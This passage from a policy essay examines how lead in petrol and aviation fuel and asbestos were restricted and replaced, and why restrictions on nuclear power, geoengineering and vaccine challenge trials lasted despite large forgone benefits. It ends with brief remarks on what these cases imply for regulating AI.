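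Together, the two refineries still use 22 million grams of lead. The larger spends $5,000 on replacing lead and receives $10,000 for its rights from the smaller, which avoids spending $15,000. The costs in this example are invented, but Newell and Rogers report that rights typically sold for less than a cent a gram in the early years. That was slightly less than the EPA's refinery model had predicted, which suggests that the model did not understate how much lead was worth to refiners.

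In 1985 the agency also let refineries bank lead by using less than the limit that year and saving the difference for 1986 or 1987. In an example from Schwartz and colleagues, a refinery makes 5 million gallons with 0.90 grams of lead per gallon instead of the permitted 1.10 and banks a million grams. It can then make 10 million gallons with 0.20 grams per gallon after the limit has dropped to 0.10. The agency expected banking to save about $200 million without adding any lead over the three years. Refiners banked 10.6 billion grams, more than the agency's highest forecast.

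Trading also made the rule harder to enforce. Because the limit was a ratio of lead to gallons, anyone who added gallons without lead created rights to sell. Hundreds of businesses, mainly large service stations, began mixing alcohol into leaded petrol to do this. The EPA had expected reports from about 250 refineries but received some 600 more from these blenders, many of them full of errors. Some firms claimed rights for petrol they had never made, and false rights could be sold several times before anyone noticed.

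### Why refiners stopped opposing the rule

In August 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review of the lead limits, and most people expected it to relax them. According to Loeb's *Leading the Charge*, many refiners had opposed regulation of lead since the 1920s, yet some now opposed deregulation. They had already paid for equipment to make high-octane petrol without lead, and keeping the limits would force competitors that had put off the expense to spend money too, rather than go back to cheap lead and undercut them. Once a firm has paid the cost of a transition, that cost no longer gives it a reason to resist the restriction.

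Small refineries still faced high costs, and trading let them pay larger ones for more time to comply. Loeb thinks trading mattered more because it made agreement possible than because it saved money. The refiners' change of mind was only one of several causes. Public opinion was also firmly against deregulation, and new evidence from the Centers for Disease Control in 1982 made deregulation even harder to defend. Makers of lead additives remained opposed throughout.

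As with DuPont, an earlier, milder rule had changed what the large refiners stood to gain from a stricter one. But the refiners were in an easier position than DuPont, because they bought their lead from other companies and still sold petrol to the same drivers after the ban.

### Aircraft that need 100 octane

Aviation petrol is the only transport fuel in the United States that still contains lead. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates that the about 175,000 piston-engined aircraft in active use burned 180 million gallons of 100LL, the standard leaded grade, in 2023. The FAA's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), published in July, aims to end the use of 100LL by the end of 2030, and in Alaska by the end of 2032, the dates Congress set in 2024.

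Many of these aircraft can use lower-octane fuel. The National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) cites the fuel company Swift's figure that its 94-octane unleaded petrol can serve more than 70 percent of the American piston fleet. In early 2025 only 36 airports sold it. At airports that sold both fuels, it cost on average 68 cents a gallon more than 100LL. Storage was also an obstacle, because most airports can offer only one kind of aviation petrol, and an airport that chose the 94-octane fuel could not supply aircraft with high-compression engines. Roadside petrol stations, by contrast, sold leaded and unleaded fuel side by side for two decades.

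High-compression engines need 100 octane, and three unleaded fuels are competing to provide it.

| Fuel and developer | Approved for, by summer 2026 | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| G100UL, from GAMI | All spark-ignition aircraft engines and nearly all aeroplanes | Helicopters, an industry specification, and reports of damage to paint, seals and tank sealant |
| 100R, from Swift Fuels | More than 1,200 engine models and 1,600 aircraft models | Authorisation for the wider fleet, expected in 2027 |
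| UL100, from LyondellBasell and VP Racing | No general approval | Final tests, then fleet authorisation, expected in spring 2027 |

The FAA has concluded that a drop-in replacement for 100LL is "not feasible". It uses "drop-in" more strictly than usual, to mean a fuel that matches every property in the 100LL specification, including lead content, so no unleaded fuel can qualify. Every aircraft will need at least a new label by the fuel tank, a handbook supplement and a logbook entry. Some may need much more, such as different pistons, a system that injects fluid to prevent knocking, or a new engine. The FAA does not yet know how many aircraft will need these larger changes or what they will cost.

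*Comments on the Draft Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), submitted by the environmental law group Earthjustice and several allies, object that approved alternatives already exist for nearly all piston aircraft. GAMI's G100UL has that approval, but only four airports were selling it in the summer of 2026. That approval covers engines and airframes but not the pipes, trucks and storage tanks that carry and hold the fuel. According to *FAA refines unleaded fuel transition framework*, from AOPA, the main American pilots' association, fuel distributors and aircraft makers prefer a specification agreed by the industry, which GAMI has only recently begun to seek. The aircraft maker Cirrus has warned that G100UL can degrade the sealant in its fuel tanks, though neither Cirrus nor GAMI has established the cause.

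Each of the competing unleaded fuels can mix with 100LL in an aircraft's tank, but no developer supports mixing its fuel with a rival's. If airports choose different fuels, a pilot who lands to refuel may find no fuel the aircraft can use. The FAA is testing mixtures and will revise its plan in late 2027.

Airports that accept federal money must keep selling 100LL until the deadline, or until a replacement meets criteria set by Congress. The FAA's deputy administrator described the 2030 schedule as aggressive (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap*). Alaska has longer because people there rely on small aircraft for trips they can't make any other way, and bulk fuel typically arrives once a year. Leaded fuel, like halon, could run out before its substitutes are ready. Only one company supplies the American market with tetraethyl lead, and it has indicated that it will eventually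 stop.

### How much the comparison proves

Cars and aircraft differed not only in their substitutes but also in other ways that would have produced the same result. The harm from cars was far larger. In the 1970s petrol accounted for about half the lead in Americans' blood. The specification for 100LL allows about 2.1 grams of lead a gallon, so the whole American fleet can use at most about 380 million grams a year, roughly 1 percent of what the EPA had expected cars to use in 1988 without tighter limits. People who live near small airports bear much of the exposure, and the EPA found in 2023 that lead emissions from these aircraft endanger public health. But a ban would still bring a much smaller national gain than it did for cars, which weakens the case for accepting a poor substitute.

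The safety rules also differ. A driver whose engine fails can usually pull over, but a pilot may not find anywhere to land. The EPA could change the fuel for the whole country by regulating a few hundred refineries, whereas aviation regulators approve a fuel for particular engines and aircraft, and someone then has to alter each aircraft. Unlike aircraft, cars also had catalytic converters, which would eventually have pushed lead out of petrol even if no one had worried about children's health.

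Weak regulation may be partly responsible for the lack of an accepted unleaded aviation fuel. Congress set no firm date until 2024, and a market of 180 million gallons a year gives refiners little reason to solve the problem early. But the chemistry is also difficult. The FAA has supported research since the early 1990s, and an industry programme evaluated 279 experimental fuels without finding one that everybody could use.

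Comparisons among road vehicles or among aircraft hold more of these things constant. For road vehicles, the EPA deliberately left some lead in petrol after 1986 only for old engines whose valves might have had no other protection. This fits the view that the availability of substitutes determines how far a restriction goes. The view fits less well for aircraft that could fly on 94-octane unleaded fuel. They have had a workable substitute for years, but most still burn leaded fuel because they share airport tanks with aircraft that have no workable substitute.

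## Asbestos: replaced in most uses, defended in a few

Asbestos is a group of minerals whose fibres resist heat, flame and corrosive chemicals. People who breathe the fibres can develop scarred lungs or cancer, usually decades later. American companies replaced nearly all of their asbestos over about fifty years, and for most of that time no general ban required them to. A few uses have survived, as leaded fuel has in small aircraft. Most of the surviving asbestos uses have a substitute, and the dispute is about the cost and time of switching.

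### What replaced it

No single material could do everything asbestos did, so each use acquired its own replacements.

| Use of asbestos | Main replacements |
|---|---|
| Pipe and boiler insulation | Glass fibre, mineral wool, calcium silicate |
| Cement water pipe | PVC, ductile iron |
| Cement roofing and shingles | Cement with cellulose or synthetic fibres, metal, vinyl |
| Vehicle brakes | Semi-metallic pads, aramid and other fibres |
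| Industrial gaskets | Graphite, PTFE, aramid |
| Diaphragms for making chlorine | Polymer diaphragms, membranes |

American asbestos consumption fell 93 percent, from a peak of about 803,000 tonnes in 1973 to about 55,000 in 1989, according to the US Geological Survey. Regulators contributed by limiting workers' exposure to the dust, which made asbestos more expensive to handle, and by banning some sprayed insulation.

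Lawsuits added another cost. In 1973 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld damages for an insulation worker whose suppliers had not warned him of the danger. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) traces the modern era of asbestos litigation to that case. Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of such claims.

Damages make a producer pay for more of the harm it causes, so a substitute that was slightly too expensive can become the cheaper choice. This reduces use only if a substitute exists, since a manufacturer without one can raise its prices, buy insurance or leave the business. It is hard to say how much liability contributed to the fall in asbestos use, because workplace limits were tightening in the same years and PVC pipe was taking sales from cement pipe for other reasons.

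### The 1989 ban and the court

In July 1989 the EPA issued a rule to phase out almost all asbestos products. Two years later the Fifth Circuit overturned most of it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. At the time, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the agency to choose the "least burdensome" adequate way of controlling a risk. *EPA to Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (Bursick and Hansen, 2025) explains that the court found the agency had not shown that it had done so. The EPA had estimated the costs of a ban and of doing nothing, but had not evaluated the milder options in between.

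The agency expected the rule to cost between $450 million and $800 million and to save 148 lives after discounting, or roughly $3 million to $5 million per life saved. The cost per life varied widely between products. The judges quoted the EPA's own figures, which covered 13 years.

| Product | Cost of the ban | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | $128–227 million | 3 | $43–76 million |
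| Shingles | $23–34 million | 0.32 | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | $46–181 million | 3.33 | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | $4–5 million | 0.60 | $7–8 million |

The judges remarked that toothpicks would kill about twice as many people over the same 13 years as the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and coatings would save. The substitutes for these products worked well enough, but PVC and iron pipes cost more, and the EPA estimated so few deaths from asbestos pipe that even a modest extra cost looked excessive. The agency argued that further benefits would come after the 13 years, but the court would not let uncounted benefits justify the rule.

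Brakes accounted for 102 of the 148 lives, at a much lower cost per life, and the judges wrote that they might have upheld that part of the rule if cost had been the only objection. But engineers had warned that some replacement brakes might not stop cars as well, and the EPA had not properly assessed how many deaths in crashes this might cause. The court also faulted the agency for refusing to weigh the toxicity of other substitutes. Manufacturers make PVC pipe from vinyl chloride, which causes cancer, and the EPA conceded that making ductile iron pipe might cause as much cancer as making asbestos pipe.

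The court was right that a substitute's own hazards matter, as became clear later with HFCs. Applied strictly, though, its demand would force a regulator to study every likely replacement before restricting a material already known to kill, and manufacturers may still choose a replacement nobody predicted. For products with no substitute yet, the judges accepted that a ban can push firms to invent one, but required the EPA to make a stronger case before banning such a product outright. The Montreal Protocol used a ban to start the search for substitutes, which a regulator facing that requirement would struggle to do.

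The surviving parts of the ban covered products that American companies had already stopped making, such as corrugated paper and flooring felt, and any new use of asbestos, so they required nobody to give anything up. According to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, the ruling led the EPA to give low priority to its power to restrict existing chemicals. Companies kept replacing asbestos anyway, and by 2000 virtually all new cars sold in the United States had asbestos-free brakes.

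### What Congress changed in 2016

In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement. The EPA now decides, without considering cost, whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. If it finds one, it must restrict the chemical to the extent necessary to end that risk. The agency considers costs and substitutes when choosing the restrictions. Before banning a use, it must consider, as far as practicable, whether feasible alternatives will be available when the ban takes effect. It can also grant temporary exemptions, including for critical uses that have no feasible safer alternative. Doubts about substitutes, which could defeat a ban under the old law, are now more likely to delay it.

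The EPA used its new powers in 2024 to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. By then, American consumption of raw asbestos was less than 0.1 percent of its peak, according to the agency's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024). Because so few people still worked with the material, the agency valued the cancers the rule would prevent at only about $6,000 a year. It estimated that the rule could save chlorine makers as much as $1 million a year or cost them as much as $7 million. With a higher discount rate, the estimated cost to chlorine makers rises to at least $34 million a year, and the benefit from preventing cancers falls to $3,000.

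A rule with those figures would have had little chance in 1991. But the figures leave out other lung diseases, several uses with no reliable data, and cleaner air from lower electricity use, which alone could be worth millions of dollars a year. Chlorine makers would have to invest $2.8 billion to $3.4 billion, but the cost to them is small by comparison because the EPA expected them to convert in the coming decades anyway, and because the new equipment would save energy.

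### The uses that remained

Chlorine makers pass an electric current through salt water to make chlorine, hydrogen and caustic soda. A porous diaphragm keeps the chlorine apart from the other two. In 2024 three companies still used asbestos diaphragms, at eight plants with about a third of American capacity. eCFR's *Manufacturing, processing, distribution in commerce and commercial use of chrysotile asbestos diaphragms*, the regulation's online text, gives most of the plants until May 2029 to stop using asbestos. A company converting several plants to membranes can keep using it at up to two of them until May 2032 and at one until May 2036, because it has to rebuild them one at a time.

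| Remaining use | Obstacle to replacing asbestos | Last date for use or sale |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement car brakes | About $5 more per brake | Late 2024 |
| Gaskets for making titanium dioxide | Reactor parts need redesigning | May 2029 |
| Chlorine diaphragms | Plants need new cells or complete rebuilding | May 2029 to May 2036 |
| Gaskets at the Savannah River nuclear site | No known material lasts as long under radiation | End of 2037 |

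Only the Savannah River site told the EPA that it had looked for an equally durable material and failed to find one. NASA can also keep asbestos brakes on its one Super Guppy cargo plane, because the EPA found that servicing them posed no unreasonable risk.

In June 2025, under a new administration, the EPA announced that it would spend about 30 months reconsidering the ban, including whether workplace controls would be enough and whether alternatives were feasible. It dropped the plan three weeks later after an outcry from opponents of asbestos, as Phillis and St. John (2025) reported in *Trump administration pulls back plan to rewrite asbestos ban*.

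By then trade associations had sued to weaken the rule, while a union and several health groups had sued to strengthen it. The American Chemistry Council (2026) and its allies argued that the EPA had gone further than necessary and had considered no real alternative to a ban, much like the argument that succeeded in 1991. On 19 November 2026 the same court dismissed all the challenges because none of the groups had properly shown that the rule harmed its members. Judge Engelhardt, writing for the court in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), did not consider whether the ban was lawful, so it stands, but no court has endorsed the reasoning behind it. Two months before that ruling, according to Bergeson (2026) in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*, another panel had struck down a rule made under the same law for the solvent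 methylene chloride.

### Olin's request for two more years

In a letter to the EPA, Olin (2023), the largest American chlorine producer, offered to support a ban that ended all use of asbestos diaphragms after seven years. The EPA gave plants switching to non-asbestos diaphragms five years. Olin sued, then dropped the suit in May 2026 to concentrate on a request for more time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA’s Chrysotile Asbestos Rule* (2026). In *Petition Under Section 6(g) of the Toxic Substances Control Act*, which the EPA posted in July 2026, the company asks to continue using asbestos diaphragms until May 2031. It argues first that no technically and economically feasible safer alternative is available.

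Engineers developed one alternative, membranes, in the early 1970s and began work on the other, non-asbestos diaphragms, in the mid-1980s. By 2024 about two-thirds of American chlorine capacity was asbestos-free, as is more than half of Olin's own production. Its competitor OxyChem is converting two plants to non-asbestos diaphragms and three to membranes, and Westlake is converting its one remaining plant. The European Union ended its exemption for existing asbestos diaphragms in July 2025.

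Membranes work well elsewhere, but Olin has reasonable objections to using them at its own sites. It estimates that converting all its plants would cost more than $3 billion. Neighbouring factories use the weak caustic soda that diaphragm cells produce, so Olin would have to dilute the stronger product from membranes and would lose nearly all the energy savings. Converting to non-asbestos diaphragms would cost only 10 to 15 percent as much, or roughly $300 million to $450 million.

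Olin mainly argues that it lacks the time to switch to non-asbestos diaphragms. It has one facility for building the new cells, and says that without an extension it would have to close a plant in Freeport, Texas, losing 460,000 tons of chlorine a year. Its figures are hard to reconcile. It gives the same loss with the extension, but calls it 50 percent of capacity in one case and 25 percent in the other. It also puts its total production with asbestos diaphragms at only about 400,000 tons.

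The company plans to convert 16 series of cells, four a year, starting in 2028. If it had begun at that rate in May 2024, using diaphragms already on the market, it would have finished those 16 a year before the deadline. Converting every cell without losing any output would take ten years, according to Olin, so an earlier start might not have saved all its capacity.

The delay is partly because Olin is developing its own diaphragm without PFAS, which it expects to test at full scale by the end of 2027. The EPA acknowledges that existing non-asbestos diaphragms contain more PFAS than asbestos ones, and Olin says they would stay in place for 15 to 20 years. This is a better argument than the claim that no alternative exists, because two more years of asbestos might avoid many years of PFAS. However, Olin's claim that the extension would not increase workers' exposure to asbestos is doubtful.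 The treatment that prolongs the life of old cells would continue for two more years, and Olin lists it among the tasks that can expose workers.

Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and bleach degrades in transport, so distant plants could not easily make up for a closure at Freeport. If the shortage would be as serious as Olin predicts, the law allows the EPA to grant an exemption to prevent major disruption to the economy or critical infrastructure, without accepting that no substitute exists.

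Congress may give Olin more than the company requested. The *Alan Reinstein Ban Asbestos Now Act of 2026*, a bill from a Democratic and a Republican senator, would ban all commercial asbestos but let chlorine makers use asbestos diaphragms until May 2032, and some until 2036.

### Countries that still mine and use chrysotile

Dozens of countries have banned asbestos, but the world still uses more than a million tonnes a year. Russia mines about half of it, and Kazakhstan and China are also large producers. India imports the most, mainly for cement roofing sheets.

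The Rotterdam Convention, a 1998 treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, requires exporters to respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept a listed chemical. Listing chrysotile would therefore not stop the trade in it. The treaty's expert committee has recommended listing it, but this requires consensus, and a small group of governments has prevented it since 2006, most recently in 2025. Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe and India have each objected at one or more meetings. Canada, which exported nearly all its chrysotile, objected until 2012, the year after its last mines stopped production. The parties have listed the other five kinds of asbestos, which hardly anyone was still mining.

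The International Chrysotile Association, an industry group, argues that chrysotile differs from other asbestos and is safe if employers control the dust. The World Health Organization has found that every type of asbestos causes cancer. The EPA rejected workplace controls as a permanent solution even for American chlorine plants, because the controls would depend on respirators that do not reliably protect every worker. Controls are less likely to protect people sawing roofing sheets on a building site.

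Mining countries have kept resisting restrictions despite known substitutes, because other companies make those substitutes. DuPont could sell its customers a new refrigerant, but a chrysotile mine has no PVC or synthetic fibre to sell. Its position is closer to that of the lead additive makers, who opposed limits on leaded petrol to the end. Importing countries have a different reason to hesitate. Under a ban, builders would pay more for roofing immediately, but most of the illness it prevents would not have appeared for decades.

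## Nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials: restrictions that gave up large benefits

CFCs, leaded petrol and most asbestos products were replaced once affordable substitutes existed. For AI Impacts' Resisted Technological Temptations project, Jeffrey Heninger studied three technologies that people held back from despite their large benefits: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, which test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the loss at $1 billion to $10 billion a year for some countries that restrict nuclear power, and at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century for geoengineering. For challenge trials, it estimates a similar sum for the Covid pandemic alone.

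Those figures would be strong evidence that a restriction can last despite a large forgone benefit, if someone could have collected the money.

### American reactors

Countries have treated nuclear power very differently. France gets about 70 percent of its electricity from it. Italy closed all four of its plants after a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident. In 2011, 94 percent of Italian voters rejected a plan to build new ones. The United States never banned reactors, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. By 2023, only two reactors begun after 1978 had been completed, both in Georgia.

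Regulation may not account for all of this. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) emphasises financial risk, saying that utilities have become unwilling to stake huge sums on projects that may fail and then ask customers to pay. Rules that change during construction are one source of that risk, so the two explanations overlap.

To estimate the loss, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) supposes that reactors built under better rules supplied 20 percent of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, in place of coal or gas. Power from a new American reactor costs roughly $150 a megawatt-hour, 80 percent of it for construction. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American price, which would cut the total to $60. Coal power costs $70 to $160 on the same basis, and gas $40 to $70. AI Impacts settles on a saving of $20 a megawatt-hour against coal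 and nothing against gas.

| Yearly gain from nuclear power | If it replaced coal | If it replaced gas |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper electricity | $16 billion | Close to zero |
| Less climate damage | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| Fewer deaths from air pollution | 20,000 | 2,000 |

The right-hand column has become more relevant over time, because coal's share of American electricity fell from 45 percent in 2010 to 20 percent in 2022, while gas's share rose from 24 to 40 percent. The comparison also leaves out wind and solar farms, which on the same measure produce power for $26 to $54 a megawatt-hour, less than even a reactor built at Korean prices. The measure makes them look better than they are, because they can't run all the time as a reactor can, but a full account of the forgone benefit would have to include them.

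Most of the loss from restricting nuclear power comes from the hazards of its substitutes. Per unit of electricity, coal kills about 800 times as many people as nuclear power, and gas about 100 times as many. Unlike HFCs, which did less damage than the CFCs they replaced, coal and gas do more damage than the reactors they substituted for, at least on average and leaving aside the spread of nuclear weapons.

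### Germany closes working reactors

Germany gave up reactors that were already running, which makes its loss easier to measure. Its government agreed around 2000 to phase out nuclear power, but a later one extended the lives of the newest reactors. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, about 250,000 people joined protests across the country. Within months the government closed eight of the 17 reactors and set 2022 as the end date for the rest. The last ones shut in April 2023.

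Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, compared what happened with what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of German power plants. The model predicts each plant’s output from conditions such as demand, fuel prices and the supply of renewable power (Deschenes 2022, *Out of phase*). They ran it with and without the closures and took the difference. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

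They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or roughly €40 to €100 for each German resident, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), put it at $12 billion. AI Impacts took its German figures from that version: $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths a year, against a gain of $0.2 billion from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents. Together with the $12 billion total, these figures imply a value of nearly $8 million for each death, so the total depends heavily on how deaths are valued.

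Whether the closures were worthwhile also depends on the chance of a disaster. If a severe accident would cost €500 billion, an invented figure, the closures would be worth their cost only if the closed reactors had a 0.6 to 1.6 percent chance of one every year. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to overestimate the danger significantly to think the phase-out worthwhile, and they suspect that behavioural biases played a part. But some voters may have been willing to pay extra to avoid a rare catastrophe. In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of residents supported the phase-out.

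Some governments have retreated from similar policies. Japan switched off all its reactors after Fukushima and later restarted some. South Korea put its phase-out on hold in 2022 over concerns about energy security. *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* (Jamison, 2026) reports that large technology companies in the United States are embracing nuclear power because data centres need so much electricity. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argues that the US government is undermining nuclear regulation for the sake of AI. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* questions whether the promised benefits of AI can justify the added risk.

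South Korea changed its nuclear policy when imported fuel looked less secure, and the United States did so when demand for power rose. In both cases the forgone benefit had grown. Rising demand in the United States also gave a few rich companies a direct interest in new reactors, whereas cleaner air had offered only a small gain to each of many people.

### Geoengineering: trillions for billions

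Stratospheric aerosol injection, the most discussed form of geoengineering, would cool the planet by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight. Scientists restricted it mainly by refusing to study it. Before 2006, they published one or two papers on geoengineering a year. Then the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year.

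According to AI Impacts, researchers tried to start two outdoor geoengineering experiments between 2010 and 2023, and neither went ahead. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, so funding was scarce, and environmental groups lobbied advisory committees and governments to stop particular experiments. Formal bans came later. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) records that many American state legislatures introduced bills between 2024 and 2026 to prohibit or strictly regulate outdoor research and use.

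AI Impacts estimates that aerosol injection would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Side effects, such as weaker output from solar panels and possibly lower crop yields, might cost up to $100 billion more. The benefit, $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, comes from avoiding most of the damage that climate change would otherwise do by mid-century. Even with the lowest benefit and the highest costs, the return is about nine to one.

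But the benefit figure assumes that solar geoengineering works. It would not stop the oceans becoming more acidic, and Skeptical Science warns that it would disrupt rainfall and might damage the ozone layer. Any country that tried it would also risk being blamed for late monsoons. Nobody can estimate the cost of these effects well without the experiments that opponents have blocked. The size of the climate damage is also disputed. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* describes the consequences for human societies so far as marginal, which would leave less for geoengineering to prevent.

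A larger problem is the baseline, since countries can also cut emissions or adapt. Taking these alternatives into account for single actors, AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year over its existing climate policies, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the global figure. A coastal city could build levees for the same money or less, and an oil company would gain only marginally.

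Solar geoengineering works within months or years, so a government that wants it in 2050 gives up little by not using it now. The loss so far is mostly research that would have shown whether it is safe.

### What a month's earlier vaccine is worth

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a comparison injection and wait for some of them to catch the disease. A challenge trial removes the wait by deliberately exposing participants to the disease. Institutional review boards, the ethics committees that American law established in 1974, rarely approve such trials. They have allowed challenge trials for flu, malaria, typhoid, cholera and dengue, and PharmaVoice reports that about 30 begin each year, or 2 percent of all infectious-disease trials. The first challenge trial of a Covid vaccine took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines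 on other evidence.

The value of a faster trial depends first on how much time it saves. Berry, Berry and colleagues (2020) built the timetable from separate assumptions in *A Cost/Benefit Analysis of Clinical Trial Designs for COVID-19 Vaccine Candidates*.

| Stage | Ordinary trial, days | Challenge trial, days |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the virus and facilities | None extra | 30 to 120 |
| Enrolling volunteers | 120 | 1 |
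| Two doses, and time for immunity to develop | 56 | 56 |
| Watching for infections | 180 | 14 |
| Application and official review | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 476 | 221 to 311 |

An adaptive trial is a good substitute for a challenge trial, so restricting challenge trials forgoes much less than the five to eight months they appear to save over an ordinary trial. An adaptive trial enrolls as many people as an ordinary one but stops as soon as the results are clear. Berry and colleagues expected this to take 246 to 306 days. A challenge trial would be faster than the shortest adaptive trial only if preparation took less than 55 days, and with 120 days of preparation it would be slower than even the longest.

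To estimate how many lives earlier vaccination would save, Berry and colleagues simulated the epidemic in each American state with different start dates for vaccination. If preparation took 30 days, the vaccine was 50 percent effective and the country gave 10 million doses a day, a challenge trial would bring approval about a month sooner than an adaptive trial. That would prevent about 1.1 million infections and 8,000 deaths in the United States. At $10 million a life, close to the value American agencies use, preventing the deaths alone would be worth $80 billion.

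Reaching trillions requires a longer delay, a worldwide scope, or both. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study estimating that challenge trials would have been one to eight months faster and saved 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life. The upper figure is exactly eight times the lower, so the study appears to count every month as equally valuable, although a vaccine that arrives just before a wave of infections saves far more people than one that arrives just after.

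Analysts also have to choose a value for each life. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* puts the value of preventing the deaths that the first year of vaccination averted at $63.5 trillion. About $55 trillion of that is in high-income countries, largely because the method sets a higher value on a life where incomes are higher.

Challenge trials probably would not have saved even a month. The ethicist Alex John London, quoted in *Vaccine Challenge Trials Present Ethical Issues to IRBs, HRPPs*, points out that researchers would still need safety data on older people and others at high risk, whom they could not ethically infect. Berry and colleagues assume a separate safety study of 5,000 people that runs during the official review and so adds no time. Large ordinary trials that began in July 2020 led to emergency authorisation in the United States that December,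 faster than any design in the model. A challenge trial could have used the same emergency procedure, but infection was so widespread that the ordinary trials produced results quickly.

### Norms, blame and lost learning

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives social norms the largest role. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators and medical ethics would have lost its standing with doctors and might not have survived. Norms are usually local, which is why France and Italy could differ so much over reactors. But scientists work across borders, so their disapproval of geoengineering had effects almost everywhere. Their disapproval was also easy to enforce while the field was just a few people who needed grants and needed journals to publish their work.

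Another explanation is that officials are blamed for harm but get little credit for benefits, so they refuse some proposals that would do more good than harm. Suppose a review board is considering a trial that would save 8,000 lives but might kill a volunteer. If a volunteer dies, everyone will know who approved the trial, but if the board refuses and 8,000 people die of an ordinary infection, nobody will connect their deaths with the decision. The same applies to reactors. People remember an accident for decades, but, as Deschenes notes, a death from air pollution is difficult to trace to a particular power plant. This explains less about geoengineering, where opponents usually stopped research well before any regulator had to rule on its use.

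Restrictions can also make a technology less valuable. Producers tend to cut costs by a steady fraction each time their total output doubles. If the fraction is 20 percent, three doublings cut the cost roughly in half, and a producer who stops building forgoes that saving. Reactors followed this pattern until about 1970. Then stricter rules and public opposition led to fewer plants and fewer experiments with new designs, so builders learned less, and high costs became another reason not to build. The forgone benefit is hard to measure afterwards, because reactors are expensive today partly as a result of the restrictions. Geoengineering faces a similar problem, since there is too little evidence of safety to allow the experiments that would provide it.

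### Who could have collected the benefit

People may also have held back because they had little to gain. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. If nobody could capture most of a technology's value, the incentive to pursue it may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

| Case | Estimated total value | What a single actor might have gained |
|---|---|---|
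| American nuclear power, replacing coal | $46 billion and 20,000 lives a year | Part of the $16 billion saved on electricity, shared between utilities and customers |
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | About $10 billion a year for a large country |
| Challenge trials for Covid | $1 trillion to $10 trillion | Cheaper trials and somewhat earlier sales |

*Calculating Private and Social Returns to COVID-19 Vaccine Innovation* finds that society gained far more from the vaccines than their makers did, though it presents its figures as an informed thought experiment. A company that finished two months sooner would have saved many lives but not necessarily sold many more doses, since demand was not changing that quickly. Companies still had something to gain. They spend billions of dollars a year on trials, and the think tank IFP argues that challenge trials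 would particularly help small firms, which struggle to pay for large field studies.

Unlike companies, governments are supposed to count benefits that no company can sell. The German government knowingly closed working plants, and its own residents bore most of the cost. Of the three cases, Germany is the best evidence that a restriction can last even when it gives up a large benefit. But that benefit was billions of euros a year in a rich country, and no actor in any of the three cases turned down a trillion dollars it could have kept.

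### When firms already sell the product

Difficulty capturing a technology's value cannot explain why a company that already earns money from it holds back. AI Impacts expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, though how much of it any firm or country keeps is a separate question. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a post that treats the American nuclear slowdown as a precedent for AI, argues that politicians would find strict rules harder to support for AI than they did for reactors, because a developer can train and release a model within a year and perhaps break even a few years later.

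A research taboo is also unlikely to work once thousands of people have built careers in a field. Norms against breaking the law could still work, and AI Impacts expects the power of norms to carry over to AI better than anything else in these cases. Such norms need a rule whose violation people can recognise. A half-built reactor is obvious, whereas a data centre training a new model may look much like one updating a search engine. Partial compliance may also achieve less with AI than with nuclear power, because a single sufficiently dangerous AI system could put everyone at risk, while halving the number of reactors cuts the waste by about half.

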